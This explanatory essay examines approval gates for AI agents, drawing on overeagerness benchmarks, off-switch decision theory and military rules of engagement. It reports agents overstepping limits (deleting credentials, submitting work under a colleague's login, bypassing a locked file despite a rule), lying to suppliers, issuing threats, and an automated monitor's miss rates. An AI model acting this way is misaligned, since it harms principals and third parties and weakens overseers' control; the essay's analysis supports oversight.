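# Approval gates for escalatory actions by AI agents that otherwise infer what their principals want

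## Agents that infer intent, and what an approval gate adds

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and placing orders. The person or organisation it works for is its principal. Principals tend to give short instructions and leave the agent to fill in the rest by intent inference, which means working out from context what the principal wants and acting on that reading without asking. An approval gate is a rule that stops the agent before a certain kind of action until someone with authority explicitly approves it. In the hybrid design, the agent infers intent for routine work but needs approval before any coercive, irreversible or hostile step, to avoid a conflict that nobody in charge chose. Armed forces divide decisions in a comparable way, and for the same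 reason, when they leave everyday judgement to units in the field and reserve certain uses of force to higher command.

### Why agents guess, and how they guess too much

Nobody can write an instruction that lists everything. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of image generation, where a user who wanted to specify every object, shadow and texture might need a prompt on the scale of the pixels. People therefore state what seems essential and leave the rest implicit, sometimes including things that matter. The assistant must then guess or ask, and asking takes up the user's time. Complaints about bad guesses predate language models. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) cites a 1999 paper in which Eric Horvitz named "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" as a problem with the software agents of the day.

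A bad guess does more harm once the software can act on it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on DevOps work, the running and maintenance of live software systems. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 kinds of task, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the object, and how far a mistake would spread. The system and the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of product and model worked through the prompts with per-action confirmation switched off. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it touched the wrong object or did more than the task needed. The prompts were vague by design, so these are not rates for everyday use. More troubling, the agents mostly failed to infer when to be careful. They were almost as ready to act when the wording placed the action on a shared production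 system, where nobody could undo a mistake.

Agents are particularly weak at keeping to restrictions that nobody has stated. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (a harness is the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools) on 48 tasks, with full instructions and again with parts of them blurred or missing. With full instructions, agents finished 77.0% of runs and kept to the restrictions in 98.7%. With the restrictions left out, they finished 77.5% and kept to them in 4.7%. Part of that drop follows from the design, since the evaluators held agents to rules that nobody had told them. But the same thing can happen when a principal forgets to mention a restriction, and the principal then gets back finished work with no sign that anything is wrong. The agents also didn't ask often. Averaged over the incomplete instructions, 8.5–10.7% of runs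 on three of the harnesses contained a question to the user, as did 26.6% on the fourth.

An overeager action serves the principal's goal but goes beyond what the principal authorised. The AI developer Anthropic keeps a log of such cases and describes several in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. Anthropic distinguishes overeagerness from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy.

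More recent models still overreach, though less often than the anecdotes might suggest. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model play the user from there. Testing three models in three situations gave 900 audits. Average overeagerness was low, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. Yet when the user only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow, the agents changed files in 6 to 31 cases out of 100, depending on the model. (In a hand check of ten verdicts on this behaviour, the human disagreed with three, all involving edits only to comments or documents.) In another situation, the agent's own login failed but a colleague's was available. One DeepSeek run reasoned that "switching accounts might be risky. Let me just try switching accounts", and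 then submitted the work under the colleague's name. The overreach therefore affected the colleague, and the simulated user objected that the submission would notify her and her team.

### A late delivery

When two organisations deal with each other, the other party may have an agent too. In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders parts from a supplier whose own agent handles orders, invoices and credit. A delivery was due on Monday, but on Thursday the manufacturer's stock system still has no record of it. The purchasing agent's only relevant instruction, which the purchasing manager wrote months ago, is to keep the production line running and hold suppliers to their dates.

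The purchasing agent could send a reminder, withhold payment, threaten to end the contract, cut the supplier's access to the manufacturer's ordering system, or delete the forecasts and drawings that the two firms share. All five steps are more or less compatible with the manager's instruction, but the agent can't tell from it which of them she would accept.

Now suppose the parts arrived on Monday at a second warehouse, where a clerk has not yet booked them in. The purchasing agent infers a default and withholds payment on an earlier invoice. According to the supplier's records, the goods arrived on time and the customer has stopped paying, so the supplier's agent suspends the customer's credit and holds the next shipment. The purchasing agent takes this as confirmation of bad faith and cuts the supplier's system access. The supplier's agent can no longer see the forecasts and gives the production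 slot to another customer. By Friday, two firms that had no quarrel are in a real dispute, and the production line that the manager wanted to protect is about to stop. Each agent acted sensibly on the records it had, but neither manager decided on any of these steps.

Withholding payment was an escalatory action, meaning a step that another party is likely to answer with a more hostile one. A reminder would probably have produced a copy of the delivery receipt. Either firm could have stopped the escalation by requiring approval, the manufacturer before its agent withheld a payment or the supplier before its agent suspended credit.

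*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending-machine business to run, with suppliers whose emails another model wrote. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before an order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had charged it without sending the goods, although they had been sent. It then emailed the supplier daily threats of legal action, shortening the notice period from 30 days to one second. One of its last demands was for $30,926.50, over goods worth $272.50. Stronger models in the study made related mistakes about delivery dates, usually by treating an order as delivered on the morning of the expected day, before it had arrived, but they tended to abandon the business rather than threaten the supplier.

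Haiku was a weak model even for early 2025, and current models are unlikely to send one-second ultimatums. The newer worry is that agents will drive hard bargains competently. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, a journalist's account of later tests by the same company, Claude models lied to suppliers and invented competitors' quotes far more often than other leading models, while GPT-5.5 was "basically clean". Agents also err by doing too little. In the simulated year of *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 placed 17 orders with suppliers that charged for the full quantity and delivered only part of it. In the case on record, it never checked the warehouse against its own orders. An approval gate doesn't help with this kind of error, because the agent never proposes anything for an approver to consider.

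Real designs can be more modest. *Flowr* (2026), a plan for supermarket supply chains, has an agent that follows up automatically when suppliers fail to reply or confirm only part of an order. Delivery delays go to a separate agent for exceptions and alerts. Of the five steps above, the follow-up agent goes only as far as the reminder.

### What the gate changes

The gated class is the set of actions that a gate covers. The manufacturer might leave reminders out and include the other four steps, since three of them put pressure on the supplier and the fourth destroys something that may be impossible to restore. The approver decides whether a gated action goes ahead. In the example, the approver is the purchasing manager, but in some systems it is another program. Approval here means explicit consent to a particular action, such as withholding payment on one named invoice. An agent cannot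 infer it from the manager's evident irritation with the supplier.

The purchasing agent remains almost as useful with such a gate. It still notices the missing delivery, chases the supplier, works out any penalty and drafts the letter, but then it stops and puts the proposal to the manager, who may know about the second warehouse or can telephone and find out. The gate thus brings in someone else's knowledge when a wrong guess would do the most damage. It also works even if nobody knows what went wrong in the agent's reasoning. The agent would have to wait for the manager whether it was about to stop payment for goods that had arrived, which is an honest mistake, or cut off access over a real delay that she would have forgiven, which is overeagerness. Anthropic makes the same argument about its own safeguards and extends it to agents hijacked by planted instructions and agents pursuing their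 own goals, because blocking the action is the defence in every case.

Three other arrangements resemble a gate, and a principal might reasonably prefer one of them for some actions.

If the manufacturer banned its agent from ever withholding payment, the agent could not use this ordinary commercial remedy against a supplier that really had defaulted, even with the manager's consent, whereas a gate would keep the remedy available. Bans also have to be enforced. Lim and Neo gave agents a task that required editing a locked file, and the agents got around the lock in 87 to 94 cases out of 100. After the experimenters added a written rule against touching such files, two of the models stopped entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, still got around the lock in 13 cases. In one of them, it described the rule as a hard constraint and then concluded that it needed to work around it. A gate that exists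 only as a sentence in the agent's instructions would have the same weakness. A gate is more reliable when the surrounding software holds the command until an answer comes.

Notifying the principal after the agent acts works for actions the principal has time to reverse. It doesn't work for the stopped payment, because the supplier's agent may respond within seconds and the manager may not read the message until hours later.

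The strictest alternative is to remove the agent's ability to act, either by denying it credentials or by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot reach anything important. This leaves no decision for anyone to misjudge in the moment, but it also limits what the agent can do. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Removing an agent's control over payments stops it from withholding one, but also prevents it from paying on time. For deleting shared data, which a purchasing agent should hardly ever need to do, removal looks like the better choice.

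Approval gates make two kinds of error. A miss lets through an action that should have been stopped, as when the software classifies the payment stop as routine bookkeeping. A false alarm stops an action that was fine, as when a reminder to the supplier waits in the manager's queue over a weekend. Reducing one usually increases the other, as Anthropic's figures for the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent, show. In that mode, a second model reviews potentially harmful actions. A quick first check let through 6.6% of real overeager actions and stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones. When a slower check with explicit reasoning reviewed whatever the first had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they rest on only 52 cases, but they show that an automated approver can let through a substantial share of overeager actions.

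### Does asking first reduce overreach?

The most direct evidence comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces OVEREAGER-BENCH, a test that measures overeager actions on harmless requests. An action counts as overeager if it falls outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises and either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as stored passwords. In a typical scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four products tested deleted the credentials.

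The benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, on four agent products and six models. Qu and colleagues included a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent would set off fewer of its traps than a scripted overeager one. They judged each run by applying fixed rules to records of its commands, tool calls and file changes.

Qu and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt could hide overeager actions. They tested 76 pairs of scenarios, identical except that one version stated what the user consented to. Removing that statement raised Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1% when it ran GLM-4.6, a model from another developer, and from 3.9% to 15.8% when it ran Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6. They conclude that an agent given an explicit boundary follows the text and stops inferring limits for itself. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because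 the 76 pairs were picked by hand. Across the 500 scenarios, where several other features also varied, the gap shrank to 2.6 points for the same model and was no longer statistically significant.

The comparison between products bears more directly on gates. Three of the four ran in a permissive mode. The fourth, OpenHands, asks before continuing.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
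|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands (asks) | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Across all the models tested, overeager rates were 5.4–27.7% in the permissive products and 0.2–4.5% in OpenHands. Changing only the product raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 1.1% to 27.7%. OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than any of the other products, so its lower overeager rates did not come from doing less.

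These numbers call for some caution. The OpenHands rates leave out runs that hit the time limit, but for the two models with published counts, these were only 12 and 15 runs out of 500. Even if all of them had been overeager, the rates would be only 6.8% and 3.2%. The automatic judge was somewhat harsh, as human reviewers upheld 19 of the 25 runs it flagged in a sample of 50. A more serious limitation is that the products differ in many ways besides asking, and nobody compared a single product with asking switched on and off. Qu and colleagues favour the explanation that the pause before acting causes the difference, which is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

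The evidence is also recent. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) lists OVEREAGER-BENCH as the only paper in its category, although a follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), had by then extended the approach to 10,000 runs. All of the evidence comes from coding tests, in which agents worked on files and repositories and did not deal with suppliers or other agents. The tests measured how often an agent oversteps its authority, but how often an overstep would start a dispute remains unmeasured.

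## When an agent should ask instead of acting on a guess

An agent that has inferred what its principal wants can act on the inference, ask first, or do nothing. Using decision theory, the agent would compare these options by their expected value, which depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how bad a wrong guess would be.

Suppose the purchasing agent has concluded, three days after the missed delivery, that the manager would want it to end the supplier's contract. Let p be the chance that she wants this, B the benefit to her if she does, L the loss if she doesn't, and c the burden of asking her, mainly a few minutes of her time. Assume for now that she is a perfect approver, who agrees when she wants the action and refuses when she doesn't.

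- Acting is worth pB − (1 − p)L. The manager gains B if the agent guessed right and loses L if it guessed wrong.
- Asking is worth pB − c. The contract ends only if the manager wants it to, so L drops out, but she pays for the question either way.
- Refraining is worth 0.

Asking is therefore better than acting when the expected loss from a wrong guess, (1 − p)L, is greater than the burden of asking, c. The benefit B does not affect this comparison because the manager gets it either way. A large benefit is a reason to skip the question only if waiting for an answer would reduce it.

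Suppose an agent is 97% likely to be right that its manager wants a contract ended. Ending it would gain $1,000 if the agent is right and lose $200,000 if it is wrong, while asking first would cost $20. The table compares this with an action that has the same figures, except that a wrong guess costs only $50.

| | Wrong guess costs $200,000 | Wrong guess costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −$5,030 | $968.50 |
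| Ask | $950 | $950 |
| Refrain | $0 | $0 |
| Asking is best when p lies between | 2% and 99.99% | 2% and 60% |

A 3% chance of losing $200,000 is an average loss of $6,000, which is more than the termination could ever bring in. If only $50 were at risk, the average loss would be $1.50, which wouldn't justify paying $20 to avoid it.

Rearranging the formulas gives the last row of the table. The agent should refrain if p is below c/B, act if p is above 1 − c/L, and ask in between. If asking is so expensive that c/B exceeds 1 − c/L, the agent should never ask. At p = 0.97, asking is worthwhile if a wrong guess would cost more than about $667. The manager doesn't need to know whether a wrongful termination would cost her $20,000 or $200,000, since the agent should ask in either case.

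### Where the idea comes from

Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described this three-way choice for programs that offer help unprompted. Horvitz gave a value to each combination of what the user wants and what the program does, then plotted the average value of acting, asking and doing nothing against the probability that the user wants the service. The lines cross at two thresholds, and the thresholds above are a special case of these. His test program, LookOut, used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate how likely a user was to want an appointment after opening an email. Depending on the estimate, it waited, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

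Horvitz's calculation assumes that the designer can put a value on each outcome and that users know whether they want the service. Both assumptions are easy to accept for a calendar, where a wrong guess opens a window that the user closes. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly, without assigning values to outcomes. An approval gate amounts to an extreme setting of this kind, in which the principal sets the upper threshold at 100% for the gated class of actions, so the agent must ask before acting, however confident it is.

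*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. The paper proves that if the human allows exactly the actions that benefit her, waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options. Waiting is better than both if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her, however confident it is that the action is good.

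If an action is worth B with probability p and −L otherwise, the robot gains the smaller of pB and (1 − p)L by waiting. In the contract example, these amounts are $970 and $6,000, so waiting gains $970. Subtracting $20 for the question gives the $950 in the table, so the off-switch game is the same calculation with free questions. The result depends on questions being free, because the robot should not wait if a question costs more than the smaller of the two amounts.

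It also depends on the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues went on to consider a person who sometimes decides wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its advantage from waiting becomes

σ² × (how closely her consent tracks the value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrides the robot's best guess).

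A robot gains more from waiting for a human's answer when it is more uncertain, and less when her answers are more erratic. If the robot is confident and the human is unreliable, it does better not to wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which models junior agents that can hand work to a senior one, similarly lowers the final threshold for asking from 1 − c/L to q − c/L if the senior is right only with probability q.

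Leaving the decision to the agent is risky because, under the formula, the robot has less reason to wait as its uncertainty falls, even if its certainty is unjustified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. An approval gate in the surrounding software holds the action however certain the agent is.

### What the person asked has to know

A perfect approver knows what she wants and understands what the agent proposes to do. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that she understands the proposal. In their example, a user wants some files deleted. She knows whether she has the old or the new of two operating systems, while the assistant knows which system its deletion code was written for. Code that matches the user's system is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new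 one. Code for the new system crashes the old one, a loss of 5, while code for the old system fails on the new one without crashing it, a loss of 1. All four combinations are equally likely.

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it holds. Her best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So always asking isn't optimal here, even though the user is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

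This result is a problem for approval gates when approvers lack the agent's information. Garber and colleagues also prove that the human can safely make every decision if the agent can tell her everything it has observed. The purchasing agent should therefore send the manager the stock record, the delivery date and the supplier's last messages along with its request to end the contract. She can then consider them together with what she knows about the second warehouse. Partial reports are less dependable, because Garber and colleagues found cases in which limited communication made it optimal for the agent to defer less often than it would with no communication.

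The assumption that the manager knows what she wants is harder to fix. She may never have considered whether a three-day delay justifies ending a contract, and she may have no settled way of weighing a reliable production line against a long relationship with the supplier. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers people like her, who have limited rationality and can't always compare their options. Horvitz's calculation and the original off-switch game both assume that the preference exists before the question, so that asking merely reveals it. If the manager makes up her mind while reading the agent's proposal, her answer depends partly on how the agent presented the case. A gate still gives her the decision, but the $950 figure no longer measures the value of asking.

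### Why the loss is hard to bound in a conflict

The calculation takes L as given, which is reasonable for many mistakes. If an agent wrongly deletes a spreadsheet, L is roughly the work needed to rebuild it. But if an agent wrongly takes a hostile step against another organisation, L includes the losses from that organisation's response and from the response to that response.

In a simple model, each hostile step in a dispute costs the manufacturer $10,000 and leads to another with probability r. The expected total cost is then $10,000/(1 − r).

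| Chance that each step leads to another | Expected total loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | $20,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 |
| 95% | $200,000 |
| 99% | $1,000,000 |

From the second row to the last, r rises by nine percentage points and the loss grows tenfold. If each step costs twice as much as the one before, the expected total is infinite once r reaches 50%. Real disputes end because firms run out of money or patience, but the model shows why a modest error about the other side can make an estimate of L badly wrong. The purchasing agent has little to base r on because it can't see the supplier's records or the instructions that the supplier's own agent follows.

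The manager can't see these things either, although she may know the people involved. Her approval confirms that she wants the contract ended, but the supplier may respond just as fiercely to a termination she wanted. B should therefore be the action's value to her after the supplier's likely response, which she can judge only if she considers that response before approving.

Some questions are for the manager to answer, and others the agent should investigate itself. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) draws this distinction for agents in general, because only users can say what they want, while agents can often look up facts about the outside world. In one of its examples, an agent wrongly stalls a task to ask the user for a ticket number that its own tools could retrieve. The purchasing agent should likewise query the second warehouse first, then ask the manager whether the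 delay, if real, warrants withholding payment. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that asking users for facts they may not know takes up their time without settling anything. It also observes that handing over a decision is most useful before the agent has committed itself, since side effects may accumulate afterwards. In the late-delivery case, the manager's judgement would have been far more useful before the first withheld payment than after the supplier had given away the production slot.

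Nobody can put a reliable figure on L for a hostile step, but the rule for asking doesn't require one. In the example, L only has to be more than $667, and the manager can be confident of that for every contract termination she can imagine. She can therefore make the judgement once, in advance, for all contract terminations.

### Gating by class and not by confidence

A designer might program the agent to ask only when its estimate of p, the probability that its guess is right, falls below the threshold. Even with the 99.99% threshold for ending the contract, the agent would skip the question whenever its estimate was higher, and that estimate would come from the same reasoning that produced the guess. If the agent overlooked the second warehouse when it inferred a default, it also overlooked it when it estimated p. Requiring approval for every contract termination avoids this problem because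 the requirement does not depend on the agent's estimate.

Agents' estimates of their own success have been too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models work on 100 difficult coding tasks and then judge the finished work. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but its true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. When Gemini's estimate was close to 100%, the work was correct only about one time in five.

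Consulting a second model can be a poor safeguard. When the three models judged the tasks before any work began, they agreed on the outcome in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared verdicts were right. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs worked better. The share of failed work that they rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. These numbers don't transfer directly to a purchasing agent, because developers have released stronger models since and coding well is different from reading a principal's wishes correctly. But they show that a model's high stated confidence can be very weak evidence that it is right.

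Acting on one overconfident guess can also cost as much, on average, as asking hundreds of questions. Suppose the agent claims more than 99.99% confidence on 300 occasions. On 299 of them it is certain to be right, but on the other it is only 97% likely to be right. Asking every time costs $6,000, which is also the average cost of not asking on that one occasion. The confidence rule therefore loses money if more than one in 300 of the agent's near-certain claims is inflated this much.

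The manufacturer also could not check whether the agent deserves such trust. To show with 95% confidence that the agent errs less than once in 10,000 contract terminations, the firm would have to observe about 30,000 terminations without a mistake, and few firms will ever end that many contracts.

Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes an agent trained in ALFWorld, a simulated household, by scoring the confidence it stated at each step against whether the whole task succeeded. Its calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. This makes confidence rules more useful for low-stakes decisions, with thresholds of 60% or so, but does little to help distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%.

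Agents can also learn to calculate when to ask. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold of 1 − c/L for an agent whose confidence is perfectly calibrated, and prove that any consistent bias in its confidence adds to the loss. They tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. One small model, trained to work through the calculation, made the right choice in all but one borderline case when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made up its own and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

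Models without such training varied widely in when they asked. GPT-5-mini passed half of its decisions to a human when its predictions were about 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano still passed on half at 91%. The same instruction to ask when unsure may therefore produce far more or far fewer questions after a change of model.

Gating actions by class has its own faults. It treats ending a contract that has been dormant for five years the same as dropping the only supplier of a vital part, so the agent has to ask even when the manager's wishes are obvious. A class can also leave out an action that turns out to matter, such as a routine reminder to a supplier with whom the firm's lawyers are negotiating. And a rule based only on classes doesn't require the agent to ask about an action outside the gated class, even when the agent is in doubt.

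*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a modern form of Horvitz's calculation. The model lists what the user might want, assigns probabilities, simulates possible answers to each question, and asks only if the expected improvement in its final choice exceeds the penalty for asking. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Those alternatives included fixed confidence thresholds, which needed retuning for each task and penalty. But the method did worse when the penalty was very high, and it still relied on the model's own probabilities. These were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals, although a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much.

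A sensible approach is for the agent to ask before every action in the gated class, however sure it is, and before any other action when it is in doubt. An overconfident agent then still needs approval for gated actions, and a doubtful one may catch a case that the manager forgot to include. This approach keeps all the false alarms of the class rule. The manager can reduce them by defining the class more narrowly, for example by exempting dormant contracts, since the software can check whether a contract is dormant without relying on the agent's confidence.

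It is less clear how many wrong guesses the added questions would prevent. In AM-Bench, agents seldom asked even when their instructions had gaps. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one benchmark on which ten language models consistently asked too little, a problem that worsened as conversations went on. It cites another on which agents tended to invent missing details. Asking when in doubt is a useful supplement to approval gates, but a principal who wants to be consulted about a high-stakes action should put it in the gated class.

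### Can an agent learn to ask less?

A manager who has answered the same kind of question fifty times may wonder why the agent still asks. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when an agent can safely learn from such answers. In each of a long series of situations, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Some mistakes are irreparable, so they measure success by the chance of getting through the whole series without making an irreparable mistake. The agent never finds out how risky its actions were and learns only from the mentor.

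Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, so that an answer in one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too rarely gets no answers in most regions and has to guess there.

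Under stronger assumptions, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's while the agent asks less and less often. The mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known family that is simple enough to learn. What the mentor would do in one situation must also be nearly as good in a similar one, a condition that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Their algorithm mostly follows the policy it has learned so far and asks occasionally at random. It also asks whenever the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. A program can measure this unfamiliarity by comparing situations, without relying on the agent's stated confidence. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to settings where an action can permanently change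 what the agent faces later.

The guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the manager would have ended the contract in error, an agent that has learned to match her will do the same. Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge this and suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent when there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

Local generalization is also doubtful in a dispute. The stock record looks the same whether the parts never left the supplier or are sitting in the second warehouse, but the two cases call for opposite responses. An agent that compared the record with past cases would find the situation familiar either way. For reminders and small discounts, where the manager answers often and mistakes do little harm, the agent could reasonably learn to ask less. Contract terminations are too rare for it to learn much from, so for those it is safer to rely on the discouraging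 first result.

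## Rules of engagement: which decisions are reserved to higher command

Rules of engagement are directives that state when, how and on whose authority military forces may use force. A ship's captain or a platoon leader usually acts on his own reading of the mission, but some decisions are reserved for a senior commander, a defence secretary or a president, however obvious the right choice seems to the officer on the scene. A manager who decides in advance that every contract termination needs her approval is doing the same thing on a small scale.

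### What the rules are for

*Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a 2020 handbook for US military lawyers, lists three practical purposes for such rules. They pass guidance on the use of force from the President and the Secretary of Defense down to deployed units, control the transition from peace to war, and help staffs plan. One operational aim is that US actions "do not trigger undesired escalation", meaning they don't push a potential opponent into responding in self-defence. In the late-delivery case, the purchasing agent provoked that kind of response when it withheld payment from a supplier that had delivered on time.

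*Rules of Engagement* (Phillips, 1993), a Canadian naval officer's thesis, opens with an incident from shortly before the 1991 Gulf War. An Iraqi MiG-25 flew six to ten miles into Saudi Arabia, and US aircraft had locked on and were ready to fire when it turned back. That evening the US commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, warned his staff against starting the war "over a single aircraft" and called for a careful review of the rules. An intruding fighter may well look to a pilot like the start of an attack, but whether shooting it down is worth a war depends on plans the pilot doesn't know.

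Some restrictions exist for purely political reasons. During the Falklands War, Admiral Woodward, who commanded British warships there, feared that London would order him to let the enemy fire first, because Britain wanted the world to see it as the wronged party. In the 1986 raid on Libya, US aircraft were allowed only one pass over their targets because political leaders did not want airmen shot down and captured. A commander could not have inferred either restriction from the military task or the law.

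Phillips also limits what higher command should decide. Modern weapons are so fast, and communications so unreliable, that a unit under threat can't wait for a distant leader's permission to fire. Governments therefore issue guidance beforehand and reserve only certain weapons or responses for themselves. He criticises US leaders for dictating the targets, weapons and timing of bombing in North Vietnam and, in December 1983, in Lebanon, because those choices belonged to commanders. By the same reasoning, the purchasing manager should decide whether to withhold a payment, but she can leave the agent to calculate the amount and draft the letter.

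### The Standing Rules of 2005

The main US document is the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Secretary of Defense approves and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued on 13 June 2005. It covers military operations abroad and the air and sea defence of the United States. The 2020 handbook still treated it as current. The Department of Defense (2023) released the text in response to a freedom-of-information request, without mentioning a replacement. It left the document's structure readable but blacked out nearly all the measures.

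The rules distinguish force used for the mission from force used in self-defence. Higher command can limit mission force for political, military or legal reasons, but a unit commander always keeps the right and the duty to defend the unit. This exemption for self-defence has limits. A commander may restrict how individual soldiers defend themselves when they act as part of a unit, and only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorise US forces to defend designated foreign forces or civilians. *Rules of Engagement* also warns that the line between mission force and self-defence can shift with the level of command and the situation on the ground. Nearly every step the purchasing agent might take against a supplier corresponds to mission force, because the purpose is to get parts delivered.

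A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic for the mission unless a superior has restricted it or it needs prior approval. Commanders adjust this default with supplemental measures, numbered options that either grant an authority or impose a limit. Three levels of command can approve these measures. The middle level is the combatant commanders, senior officers who each run US operations in a region or for a particular function. The examples in the table come from the readable parts of the released text.

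| Who approves | Measures | Starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| President or Secretary of Defense | 001–099 | Forbidden until approved | Protecting designated citizens of other countries during an evacuation |
| Combatant commander | 100–199 | Forbidden until approved | Using pepper spray and other riot control agents to protect staff and buildings |
| Subordinate commanders | 200 and above | Allowed until forbidden | Keeping ships 50 nautical miles from two countries' coasts |

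The readable text reserves several other decisions to the Secretary of Defense. They include stopping foreign shipping in interception operations, breaking into information systems to deceive an enemy, using email for psychological operations, and disrupting foreign navigation devices in peacetime. Few of these involve firing a weapon, but another government might object strongly to any of them even if nobody were hurt.

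The rules on tactical deception come closest to a test for escalation. Combatant commanders can authorise deceptions themselves, but they must send a plan up for review if it meets any of seven criteria. One is a significant effect on a country that isn't the target, and another is that the plan "could be interpreted as demonstrating hostile intent". A planner applying this last criterion has to consider how the other side would read the action, which may differ from what the planner intends. The purchasing agent should have considered the same thing before it withheld payment.

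The Department of Defense text includes sample messages that show how the measures work. They concern a fictional border conflict between two US allies, Purple and Yellow. Under the first message, US forces must stay neutral, keep 50 nautical miles from both coasts and warn American merchant ships away. A second message, sent after the fighting dies down, lifts the distance limit. Ships must then watch the forces of a third country, Orange, which may try to restart the conflict, and discourage them by every means short of armed force. Each message has a serial number, which helps staff ensure that every unit is using the latest rules. It also has a paragraph explaining the policy behind it, so that a captain can reason from that policy in cases the measures don't cover.

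A unit that wants more authority must send a request up the chain of command, explaining why the existing rules don't fit its mission, and any headquarters along the way can refuse it. Each commander may add restrictions but can't remove those imposed from above. A commander who tightens rules that the Secretary of Defense has approved must also notify the Secretary, who has reason to want to know because overcautious forces can fail too.

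A company could copy this asymmetry. The purchasing manager might let warehouse staff tell the agent to stop chasing a particular supplier, but not let them authorise it to withhold a payment. She would also want to know about any restrictions they add, since a forgotten one could leave a missing delivery unreported for weeks.

### Choosing the default

Military lawyers use "permissive" in two senses, which is confusing. *Rules of Engagement* calls the measures reserved to the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander "permissive" because each permits something otherwise prohibited. It calls the measures delegated to subordinate commanders "restrictive" because each takes away a freedom they already have. The Standing Rules as a whole are also supposed to be "permissive", but in the sense that commanders don't need permission for ordinary weapons and tactics.

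The choice of default matters most when nobody has foreseen a case. If actions are allowed until someone forbids them, an unforeseen harmful action goes ahead (a miss), whereas if they are forbidden until someone approves them, an unforeseen useful action has to wait (a false alarm). A principal should therefore choose the default whose mistakes would be easier to tolerate.

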